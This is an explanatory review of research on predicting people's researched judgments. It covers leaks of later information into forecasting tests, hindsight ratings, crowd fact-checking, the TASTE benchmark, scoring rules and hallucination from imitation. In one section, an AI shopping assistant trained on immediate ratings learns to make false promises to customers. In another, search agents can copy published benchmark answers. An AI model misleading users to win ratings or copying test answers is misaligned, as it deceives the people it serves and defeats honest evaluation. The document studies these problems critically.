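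Even a correctly dated page can leak later information, because a present-day search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, before the pandemic, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A search engine in 2018 might have ranked pages about the city's sights or railways higher. We can't be sure, since nobody ran the same search in 2018, but a forecaster who saw those results would have a hint that the institute was going to matter.

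Some tests reveal the answer even without a search. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher gives the question to a model in 2025. A model that knows the year and knows that the question has resolved can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of shortcut.

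Published benchmarks have a related problem when an AI agent can search the web during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of search results: those that expose only a benchmark's name or a question's identifier, those that reveal context about the question, and those that contain both the question and the official answer, which the agent can copy. A page of the third kind exists only because somebody published the test, even though the underlying facts may be decades old.

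### Does later evidence always help?

In a small comparison, *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) found no advantage in letting a reader see later evidence. A language model read the records attached to a company's closed cases, one record at a time, and identified the reasons for each outcome. It saw each record along with earlier ones in one version, and later records as well in the other.

Wu scored the model from 0 to 1 by how well its set of reasons matched the correct set. It scored 0.587 with only earlier records and 0.534 when it also had later ones. Hindsight may have led the model to read the eventual reason into early records that didn't support it, or the extra text may have distracted it. But there were only 33 cases, and Wu notes that the difference amounts to changed answers in about two of them and could be chance. His only firm claim is that restricting the model to what was available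 at the time did not measurably reduce its accuracy in this test.

That is useful to anyone who must run such a system before the outcome, but 33 cases are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The result also doesn't show that leaks are harmless, because Wu's later records added detail to a case whose outcome people already knew, whereas a leaked forecasting page can contain the answer itself.

### Citations as labels for research

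Developers who want a model to judge research ideas need labels for which ideas were good. They could use later citations, which are free and don't require an expert to read anything. For example, a developer could collect papers from early 2024, rank them by how quickly they gathered citations over the next fifteen months, and ask a model to predict the ranking from a description of each project.

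Citations depend heavily on later events, though. *DeepSeekMath*, a paper from February 2024, introduced a training method called GRPO. Interest in the method grew enormously after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with it. An expert who read the paper carefully in February 2024 could have judged that the method was simple and saved memory, but R1 did not yet exist for them to look up. If a model ranks this paper too low, the error may come from poor judgment about research or from not knowing the future, and we can't tell which from the citation count.

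The input can also leak information about the results, because researchers usually write an abstract after they have them, and they describe a method more confidently if it worked. The developer would have to remove the results and any hints of them, or use proposals written before the experiments. *TASTE* avoids the dependence on later citations by asking researchers to compare proposals. Its labels are the researchers' opinions, so they don't show which projects would have succeeded, but they are much closer to the slow judgments that a predictor could hope to match.

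### Using hindsight on purpose

A label sometimes needs hindsight. In the shopping experiment from the first section, customers who rated an assistant straight away rewarded it for false promises. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that an immediate rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. If the customer sees the consequences before giving a rating, the assistant gains less from raising false hopes.

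Waiting for real consequences is slow and can harm people, so the researchers simulate them. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model predicts what would probably happen next, and the customer then gives a rating. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. As long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, the assistant can't improve its rating by distorting the simulation.

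Liang and colleagues tested the trained assistants with 200 participants in ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after simulated consequences. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirements, and then rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
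|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(The real value is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that does.)

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so nobody could have told from them which assistant was giving better advice.

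Caplan's study of anaesthetists suggests that knowing the outcome distorts judgment, while this experiment suggests that it improves judgment. The difference is in what people learned from the outcome. The customer learned whether a television had 8K resolution, which was already settled when they asked and which the assistant could see in its product table. In Caplan's cases, the severity of an injury gave reviewers no information that the anaesthetist could have had beforehand.

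A hindsight rating can penalize good advice, as when a customer buys a reliable television that happens to break after a week. Over thousands of purchases such bad luck would mostly average out, but the ratings would be noisier, and a person judging a single case should still ask what the adviser could have known. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulations may not suit decisions with long chains of consequences. A simulated outcome also can't contain facts that the simulator lacks.

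### Keeping later facts out

The easiest remedy is to date everything, including the question, each document and each person's answer. Dates reveal many leaks, but the dates on web pages are often wrong. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

A correct date isn't always enough either. In a separate forecasting experiment, Wu used only information available at each point in time, but this included a field where staff recorded the stage a case had reached. Late in a case, that field nearly revealed the outcome. Whether that counts as a leak depends on when somebody needs the forecast. If they need it a month before the outcome, the test should use the records available then.

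Frozen archives are safer because the relevant pages are copied before the outcome and nobody can update the copies afterwards. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this, although they didn't test it. They also describe a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch that stores old pages but still uses Google's current ranking to choose among them. The "wuhan" problem could therefore remain. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older model, and accept that the search results may be much worse.

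Filtering out live web pages that mention later events can make a forecasting test too easy. An article may have pointed to the wrong answer before its publisher corrected it, and removing it hides evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time. Searching an archive instead doesn't stop a model from using later facts it learned in training. Stated training cutoffs can be off by a few months, so Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap after the cutoff, or using only questions from after the model's release.

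The most reliable method is to use questions that are still unresolved, because a model can't find an answer that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters may have to wait years for results, so this is a slow way to compare models.

For slow judgments the wait can be much shorter, because the predictor forecasts a person's answer rather than the event. In the plan for 1,000 claims, the team could record the predictor's forecast just before the main group starts work and have the slow judgments about 25 minutes later. Very little news would arrive in between. The team would need claims too new to have been fact-checked, and it would have to use them quickly.

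## How well have slow judgments been predicted from the input and fast judgments?

Evans and colleagues made an early direct attempt to predict slow judgments in 2018, hoping that cheap fast judgments could replace most of the expensive slow ones. Ought illustrates the idea with a blog's statement that the San Juan city council had voted unanimously to impeach its "Trump-hating mayor". Anyone can quickly guess whether that is true, but most people would need research to be sure. If the guesses usually agree with the researched answers, a developer might do better to buy many guesses and a few researched answers than to spend the whole budget on research.

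### The 2018 project

Volunteers gave three successive answers to each closed-book estimation question and each open-book claim from PolitiFact. One of the estimation questions was whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles.

| | Estimation questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for the three stages | 15, 60 and 180 seconds | 30, 90 and 360 seconds |
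| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

The researchers set aside some of the slow answers at random and had several algorithms predict them from the remaining data. The scores below are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Estimation questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.123 |
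| Best algorithm with 97% of the slow answers removed from training | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| "Clairvoyant" | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| "Clairvoyant mean" | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best algorithm reduced the error by 29% on estimation questions and by 10% on political claims. It was a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a line to how they changed over time. It ignored who gave each answer and what the question said. It could do this because the same questions appeared in the training and test data.

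So these scores measure how well other people's answers predict Alice's answer, and they are almost no evidence of how well the input predicts it. If nobody had answered a question yet, the regression would have had no information specific to that question. Evans and colleagues also tried language models, which can read the questions, but the models available in 2018 overfitted the small dataset.

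The scores also provide little evidence of how well Alice's slow answer can be predicted from her own fast one. To keep the test separate from the training data, the researchers removed her medium answer to the same question and removed her fast answer 80% of the time.

### Does the smaller gain on political claims show an information gap?

We would expect this difference from an information gap. People could research the political claims, so their slow answers depended partly on pages that no algorithm was given. But the study can't show that the missing pages caused the difference.

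The two tasks used different questions, which may have differed in difficulty for reasons unrelated to research. The political dataset also had fewer answers per question. About a third of the judgments were slow, or roughly 2.6 slow answers per estimation question and 1.5 per political claim. An algorithm that relies on other people's answers to the same question will predict poorly when there is often only one such answer, or none. This causes learning error, which more labels would reduce.

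Answers also differed less between the fast and slow stages than the researchers had hoped, although people often started near 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other. If research seldom changed an answer much, missing research can't account for much of the error. A fair test would have had volunteers judge the same claims, some with the search tool and some without it.

### What the clairvoyant baselines reveal

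The "clairvoyant" predictor has the correct answer and forecasts that everyone will give it with complete confidence. It does much worse than always predicting 50%, because people are rarely completely sure. If a claim is true and Alice says 70%, the clairvoyant's squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a forecast of 50%.

"Clairvoyant mean" also uses the correct answer, but it forecasts the average answer people give to true statements, or to false ones. Judging by the scores, these averages were roughly 66% and 34%.

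On political claims, this predictor beat the best real algorithm, so a model that could work out PolitiFact's verdicts would probably have predicted the volunteers' judgments better. On estimation questions, the real algorithm did better. Other people's answers show which questions are confusing or misleading, which can't be learned from the correct answer alone. Knowing the truth reduced the error by about the same amount on both tasks (0.027 and 0.025), even though only the political claims allowed research, so the baselines don't separate information gaps from reasoning gaps either.

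Squared error is the same whichever of two numbers is treated as the prediction, so the clairvoyant's score of 0.242 is also the average squared error of the volunteers' slow answers as judgments of whether the claims were true. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. With a search tool and up to eight minutes, the volunteers leaned toward the right answer on average, but their confident mistakes cancelled nearly all of the benefit. They can't have found, or understood, most of what had persuaded the fact-checkers.

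The result with 97% of the slow answers removed seems to support the original idea more. The best algorithm kept about two-thirds of its advantage over always answering 50% on estimation questions, and slightly more on political claims. This is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few slow answers, but fast answers are bound to be good substitutes when they hardly differ from slow ones.

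Evans and colleagues called their dataset's limitations serious. They couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of the volunteers were equally skilled, which left algorithms with few personal differences to learn. They recommended tasks that need more thought and research, with many more answers per person. They had begun one such task, in which researchers judged how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few people volunteered. Ought has since discontinued the web app that collected the answers.

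### Half a minute with a headline

The best evidence that fast judgments can predict slow ones comes from *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), which was designed to test whether ordinary people could help social media companies identify false news. The study used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected, mostly for spreading widely, covering civic or health topics, or looking likely to be false.

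Three professional fact-checkers read each article in full and researched its central claim. Separately, 1,128 Americans each rated 20 of the articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence. Half of these raters also saw the publisher's web domain. Raters took 36 seconds per article on average, so hardly anyone can have looked things up.

Both groups rated accuracy on seven scales, which the researchers averaged. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. All three put an article in the same category ("true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure") only 49% of the time. The fact-checkers were experienced, and the researchers found that the disagreements in a trial round came from reasoned differences, not sloppiness.

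The average rating from eight laypeople who saw the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. That isn't significantly below 0.62, the fact-checkers' correlation with one another. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66, which is significantly above 0.62. So a small group of laypeople who had barely glanced at the articles seems to agree with the fact-checkers as well as the fact-checkers agree with one another.

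This comparison makes the crowd look better than it should, though, because the 0.62 is the correlation between individual fact-checkers, while the crowd's ratings are compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy. If a fourth fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the three, they would correlate at about 0.72 with the average. The 22 laypeople with a headline did a little worse than that.

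Four journalists who also fact-checked the articles give a better idea of what research adds. Their average rating had a correlation of 0.81 with the original fact-checkers' average. Squaring the correlations shows that the journalists could predict 66% of the variation in that average, and the crowd of 22 could predict 44%. The headline, the publisher's name and common knowledge were therefore enough to predict about two-thirds as much of the variation as a separate research effort could. The remaining third reflects research, reading the full article and professional skill, in unknown proportions.

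This is the best case that an input often carries much of what research would reveal. A headline contains clues beyond its literal claim, such as sensational wording, and a reader can compare it with everything they already know about the world. (The laypeople also gave their ratings a few weeks after the fact-checkers finished, so some may already have seen an article debunked.)

Allen and colleagues found that a crowd's ratings predicted fact-checkers' judgments better when the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had been unanimous about the articles, and 74% to 78% of the time if they had disagreed.

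The study also concerns averages. Individual laypeople often misjudged headlines, and a crowd's success at predicting the average of three experts' judgments doesn't mean that anyone can predict what Alice will conclude after half an hour of searching. The researchers couldn't check how Facebook had chosen the articles. They considered whether Facebook had supplied easy ones, but their crowd method did even better on a set of headlines from earlier research, so Facebook's set was at least harder than that one.

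### Ten minutes with a research proposal

Judging AI safety proposals is harder than judging headlines, which are short and cover a subject most adults know something about. Baig and colleagues tested this harder kind of judgment in August 2026 with the benchmark *TASTE*. It gives a model two proposals, each under 300 words, that a language model wrote in response to a research question. The model being tested must predict which proposal an experienced researcher scored higher.

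Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. For every 15 proposals, they had 90 minutes to work alone and another 60 to discuss disagreements with a partner before revising their scores. That averages six minutes alone and four in discussion per proposal, which is short for a slow judgment.

Before discussion, two researchers who scored the same proposals agreed about which was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that a researcher had revised after discussion *and* held with strong confidence. It was lower when only one of these conditions applied, at 59% for confident judgments before discussion and 49% for all judgments after it. Each judgment was compared with those of researchers outside the discussion, so agreement would not have risen just because discussion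 partners persuaded each other.

The average of the partners' original scores reached only 57%, so the discussion seems to have done more than cancel out noise. However, the 68% figure is based on about sixty comparisons.

The benchmark keeps only pairs that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with the label on these pairs about 77% of the time. Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%.

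### Which gap explains the models' errors?

In small experiments in *TASTE*, Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% at its highest reasoning setting. It gained the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time, which suggests a reasoning gap. But no other model improved with more computation in both formats, and the 12-point gain amounts to only about 11 pairs.

Adding the instructions given to the human raters also raised Fable 5's score, from 46% to 60%. The instructions contain facts that can't be inferred from the proposals, for example that raters should penalise an idea that repeats a widely read public paper but not one that a colleague is privately working on. Without them, the model had incomplete information about the raters' task.

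Raters were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its research question, but models still judged by it. In the most informative experiment, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Removing part of an input can't add information, so the models must have been misusing what they had. This is a reasoning gap, or at least an unhelpful tendency from training, though 18 pairs is a tiny sample.

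Models also had to predict a specific researcher's verdict without knowing anything about that researcher, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' other scores and comments, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66% but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like. With these examples, some models had information about the raters but couldn't use it well.

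Baig and colleagues also had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements between discussion partners by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Experience, or experiments that nobody has run |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Nothing factual |
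| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Finding the paper |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | A clearer question or instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

These reasons explain why people disagreed with one another, not why models failed, but they show where the deciding considerations were. Misreadings are failures to use the input, which a careful model shouldn't make. Only the 9% about earlier work clearly involves a document someone could look up, and a model may well have learned about that work in training.

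The two largest causes, 44% of the total, concern what a researcher expects and values, neither of which is in the proposal. A predictor without knowledge of the researcher therefore has an information gap, and searching the research literature would do little to close it.

### Could anyone search?

The models apparently could not search for information. Their prompts contain the proposals, the instructions, sometimes the examples, and a request for an immediate answer, but no mention of a search tool.

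It is less clear whether the human raters could search for information, because their instructions neither allow nor forbid it. The instructions tell anyone unfamiliar with this kind of research to skim Anthropic's alignment blog first, so the raters weren't strictly closed-book. With six minutes per proposal, they can't have researched much.

They did get outside evidence from their partners. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether attacks on a model leave detectable traces, and said she hadn't seen relevant papers. Her partner preferred another idea and cited research showing that models under such attacks sometimes lie. She then rated the two proposals closer together. The label records her revised opinion, but a model that predicts it isn't given the conversation.

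The human figure of 77% isn't quite comparable with the models' scores, because the people had talked to a colleague about the proposals, and before those talks researchers hardly agreed. People's lead also depends on four proposals that each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without them, people score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%.

### A small test

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will typically score within about five points of 50%. The best of 19 such models would score about 60% on average, which is what Fable 5 scored. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but its score alone is weak evidence that any model can do this task.

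Doing well on other tasks doesn't seem to mean a model will do well on this test. Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although Baig and colleagues place both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

One score of 41% or less among 19 models isn't surprising, since about one guesser in twenty would score that low by luck. A model that only lacked information should be right about half the time. If a model is *reliably* wrong more often than that, the input must contain a usable signal that the model applies in the wrong direction, perhaps by favoring proposals that answer the question neatly.

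AI models have shown good research judgment on at least one other test. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems and had them choose a series of experiments for a separate coding agent to run. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert on each task with less than half the computing time for experiments (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models could find out whether an idea worked because they saw the results of each experiment before designing the next, whereas on *TASTE* they had to guess what somebody else thought of the idea.

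## What should a model predict when the deciding evidence lies outside the input?

For the eighteen governors who each said they had cut state spending, a predictor that must give one number does best with 0.6. But Alice, who looks up each budget, will answer either 0.95 or 0.05. A better forecast is a distribution over her possible judgments, with a 61% chance that she answers 0.95 and a 39% chance that she answers 0.05.

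The single number hides something useful. Compare a claim that a certain bill will pass next year, where the evidence is so mixed that everyone who researches it still answers about 0.6. The average is the same, but research would nearly settle the governor's claim and would tell us almost nothing new about the bill. The variance of the predicted distribution measures this difference. Seeing the budget would cut the predictor's average squared error by 0.19, while seeing the research on the bill would hardly cut it at all. (Someone who only has to bet on the governor's claim can use 0.6 and ignore the peaks.)

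### What different scores teach a model

What a model learns to output depends on the score its developers use in training and on the form of answer they allow.

| Form of answer | Training score | Best output for every governor |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Squared error | 0.6 |
| One number | Log loss | 0.6 |
| One number | Absolute error | 0.95 |
| A probability for each possible judgment | Squared error or log loss | 61% on 0.95, 39% on 0.05 |
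| One judgment | 1 point for a match, 0 otherwise | 0.95 |

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model can give only one number, log loss treats Alice's 0.95 as 95% "true" and 5% "false", and the best answer is again the average. So switching from squared error to log loss doesn't produce two peaks unless the developers also let the model give each possible judgment its own probability.

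Suppose the scale from 0 to 1 has ten equal ranges. A forecast that correctly predicts the two peaks, one in each end range, has an average log loss of 0.96 bits. A forecast that gives every range 10%, as one would with no information, has a loss of 3.3 bits. A smooth hump around 0.6 that leaves only 1% for each end range has a loss of 6.6 bits, twice as much.

Language models are already trained with log loss to give a probability to every possible next token, so in principle they can learn both peaks. But users normally see only one answer sampled from that distribution. For the governors, that answer would be 0.95 or 0.05, which looks just like an answer from somebody who has read the budget.

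*StartLux-Decision* (2026) defines a scoring rule as *proper* if reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't meet this standard for distributions, because a model gets the highest expected score by putting all its probability on the most likely answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

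*SanSi* (2026) corrects the reward by subtracting the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. Suppose a model gives 90% to Alice answering 0.95. Choosing that answer earns 0.61 − 0.90 = −0.29 on average, while choosing 0.05 earns 0.39 − 0.10 = 0.29. Training therefore moves probability from the first answer to the second until both earn zero on average, which happens at 61% and 39%. If the developers know the right label for every training example, they can instead apply a proper score directly, as *Narrow Decision Models* does.

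Some developers train models to predict distributions because their labellers have information that the model won't. *Z-Reward* (2026) is a model that scores computer-generated images. Its human scorers could consult a long, changing guidance document and compare several images made from the same prompt, but the finished model usually scores one image at a time. Its developers trained it to predict a distribution over scores, and they take the average when they need one number.

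### Why expected later belief equals present belief

Let C mean that a claim is true, and let F be what a person will find when she researches it. Probability theory says that

P(C) = Σ P(F = f) × P(C | F = f)

where the sum runs over everything she might find. If she responds rationally to a finding f, her later belief in C will be P(C | F = f). The right-hand side is then the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she now thinks each one is. So her expected later belief equals her present belief, which for the governors is 0.6.

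The rule allows beliefs to move a long way. In Evans's slides, Alice's belief in Romney's claim falls from 50% to 25% and then to 0%, which is fine as long as she didn't know in advance that it would fall. LessWrong's page on *conservation of expected evidence* explains that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. If Alice is at 25% and thinks research has a 90% chance of lowering her to 20%, she must also think it has a 10% chance of raising her to 70%. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) argues that merely imagining possible results gives a person no new information, so it should leave her beliefs unchanged.

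A model's predictions about an ideal deliberator can be checked against its own probability that the claim is true. An ideal deliberator knows everything the model knows, finds out more, and reasons perfectly, so the average of the judgments the model predicts for it must equal that probability. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives a claim a 40% chance of being true but is certain that an ideal deliberator would end up at 5%. If it is certain of that, its own probability should already be 5%.

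Real people can break the rule. *Superconditioning* (2024) notes wide agreement among philosophers that it fails as a general requirement of rationality, because beliefs can change for reasons other than new evidence. A person may forget something or get tired, for example. Real people also respond to evidence in predictably imperfect ways:

- Bago's participants believed fewer false headlines after thinking and about as many true ones, so their average belief fell in a direction that a predictor could have anticipated.
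- Searching raised average belief in the articles that Aslett's participants checked, including the false ones.
- Evans's volunteers were so cautious that they gave true statements an average probability of only about 66%.

Even a predictor that is certain a claim is true should forecast about 66% for a typical volunteer's judgment. Developers who want both the truth and a person's judgment should ask the model to forecast each separately, because forcing the two forecasts' averages to match would make at least one of them worse.

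### The imitation gap

Imitation learning trains a model to copy a teacher's actions. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the teacher can see things that the model can't. They call the resulting difference in behaviour the *imitation gap*.

One of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end. The copier starts in the middle and can see only a short way. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left in half the cases and right in the other half. Both kinds of case look the same to the copier, so the closest it can get to copying the teacher is to step left or right at random until it sees an end of the corridor.

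If each end is 20 steps from the middle, a sensible agent that, like the copier, can see only one step ahead would pick a direction, walk until it could see the end, and turn around if the goal wasn't there. This takes 39 steps on average. The copier wanders randomly and takes about 381, because it never learns to search from a teacher that didn't need to.

Weihs and colleagues prove that the best copier averages the teacher's actions over all the situations that look the same to it. The same averaging produces 0.6 for the governors. But averaging actions can give a result much worse than a compromise.

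Their other example has four doors. Three are unlocked. One of these has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two each have a penalty of 2. The fourth door has a reward of 1 but needs a code, which an agent can learn only by trial and error. The teacher knows where the reward of 2 is and opens that door, so the copier opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. Learning the code would earn it 1 point every time, but the teacher never demonstrates that.

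Weihs and colleagues propose that the student copy the teacher selectively. An additional model estimates how well the student could reproduce the teacher's action in each situation. The student copies the teacher where the estimate is high and learns from rewards elsewhere. On a set of simulated tasks, this did better than pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and standard combinations of the two.

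A dataset of researched verdicts can create the same problem. If it contains a governor's statement and Alice's verdict but not her search, every example shows a confident answer following directly from the statement. Alice looked up a budget to reach her verdict, but a model trained on this dataset gets no example of doing so.

### From copied answers to invented ones

In 2021, Leo Gao applied this argument to language models in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, where "behavior cloning" means plain imitation of human demonstrations. When a model samples an answer from what a better-informed person might say, this is mathematically equivalent to guessing the missing fact and then acting as if it had observed it. The model also copies how often people ask questions. Experts rarely need to ask, so the model rarely outputs questions, even though it has less information.

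Gao points out that missing computation can cause a similar problem. If a person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, a model that is bad at arithmetic will copy that habit and use the calculator too seldom, even though it has the same facts as the person. So copying people can make a model overconfident because of a reasoning gap as well as an information gap.

John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, made a similar argument in a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, one example was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If a model hasn't learned the answer, "Solo", from its original training text, training it to give that answer teaches it to answer questions when it doesn't know. The label is correct, but the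 model could not have worked it out. Schulman said the same thing can happen when developers train one model on another's answers.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a version of this idea. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact.) They asked Google's PaLM 2-S a large set of factual questions, repeating each one 170 times with varied prompts. If the model never answered correctly, they classed the fact as unknown to it. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, keeping the total number of examples constant.

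The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, the unknown facts did little harm. With longer training, test accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. In the most extreme case, a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% accuracy on test questions it had originally answered reliably.

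These results fit Schulman's argument, but it is also possible that fine-tuning damaged the model's stored knowledge instead of teaching it a habit of guessing. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this by teaching models invented facts about either realistic names or random identifiers. If learning unsupported answers creates a general habit of guessing, both kinds of facts should do similar harm. But the facts about realistic names made the model forget real facts, while even a million facts about random identifiers did almost no harm.

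Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference between similar names is a main cause. For instance, training a model on a made-up city in Greece can lead it to make mistakes about Milan. They reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 percentage points to 2 by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier predictions, and it still learned nearly all the new facts.

This weakens Gekhman's experiment as evidence for Schulman's argument but doesn't refute the argument. Both experiments mainly measured whether models lost knowledge they already had, while Schulman was concerned with how models answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a more relevant 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses that its developers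 paired with such questions in training, so it answers confidently if those responses were confident.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can start inventing facts before any fine-tuning. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will need facts that never appeared there. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays after this initial training. The model learns to write like the people who wrote the text, who knew the birthdays they mentioned.

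Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. It also counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly by spelling out the word. The miscount was a reasoning gap, but more reasoning would not have produced the birthday.

### Can language models predict how people will disagree?

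To forecast two peaks, a model has to predict how judgments are spread as well as which one is most common. Researchers have tested this mainly with survey answers and quick labels, such as whether a post is hateful. Little of the spread in these data comes from people finding different documents, so the results are only indirect evidence about judgments people make after doing research.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models could predict the distribution of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Larger models generally did better, so today's models may well score higher, but Claude did no better when it reasoned first, scoring 39.5.

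Hu and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to be helpful assistants. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. This suggests that an ordinary chatbot may be poorly suited to forecasting two peaks.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that, on items that strongly divided people, models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers beat ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. But the ordinary models predicted the spread of people's judgments better in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step before answering. The problem may therefore be training on problems with one right answer rather than reasoning itself, since the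 models trained this way tended to reason as if everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way. Longer reasoning rarely helped them.

Asking the model what share of people would choose each label nearly always predicted the spread of labels better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Sampling usually worked better for predicting the majority label.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, help explain why longer reasoning does so little. They had seven reasoning models each answer questions after reading another model's reasoning. The questions came from datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. On one dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, but under 9% of the variation in how far the predicted distribution was from the human one. This distance depended mostly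 on which model was reading the text. Reasoning usually brought the distribution a little closer to the human one, but its main effect was to determine the top answer.

Longer reasoning can even make models less likely to recognise uncertainty. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers couldn't be determined. The models recognised this 77.1% of the time when answering directly and 62.1% of the time under the instructions that asked for the most reasoning. Accuracy on comparison questions hardly changed.

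Training on the full spread of human labels helps, but it has drawbacks. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models trained on the proportions of people choosing each label had a divergence of 0.36 from the human distribution, compared with 0.57 for models trained on majority votes. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that such training improved predictions on disputed comments but worsened them on unanimous ones. The models also marked too many comments as disputed and were poor at identifying which ones were.

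Comparing several models may be a better way to find disputed cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with one another much more on texts that people also disagree about. That wouldn't necessarily work for the governors, because several models could all predict 0.6 while the researched answers split between 0.95 and 0.05.

### Scoring "I don't know" and requests for evidence

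A model that lacks the deciding fact could decline to answer, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a stated threshold. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns

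p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

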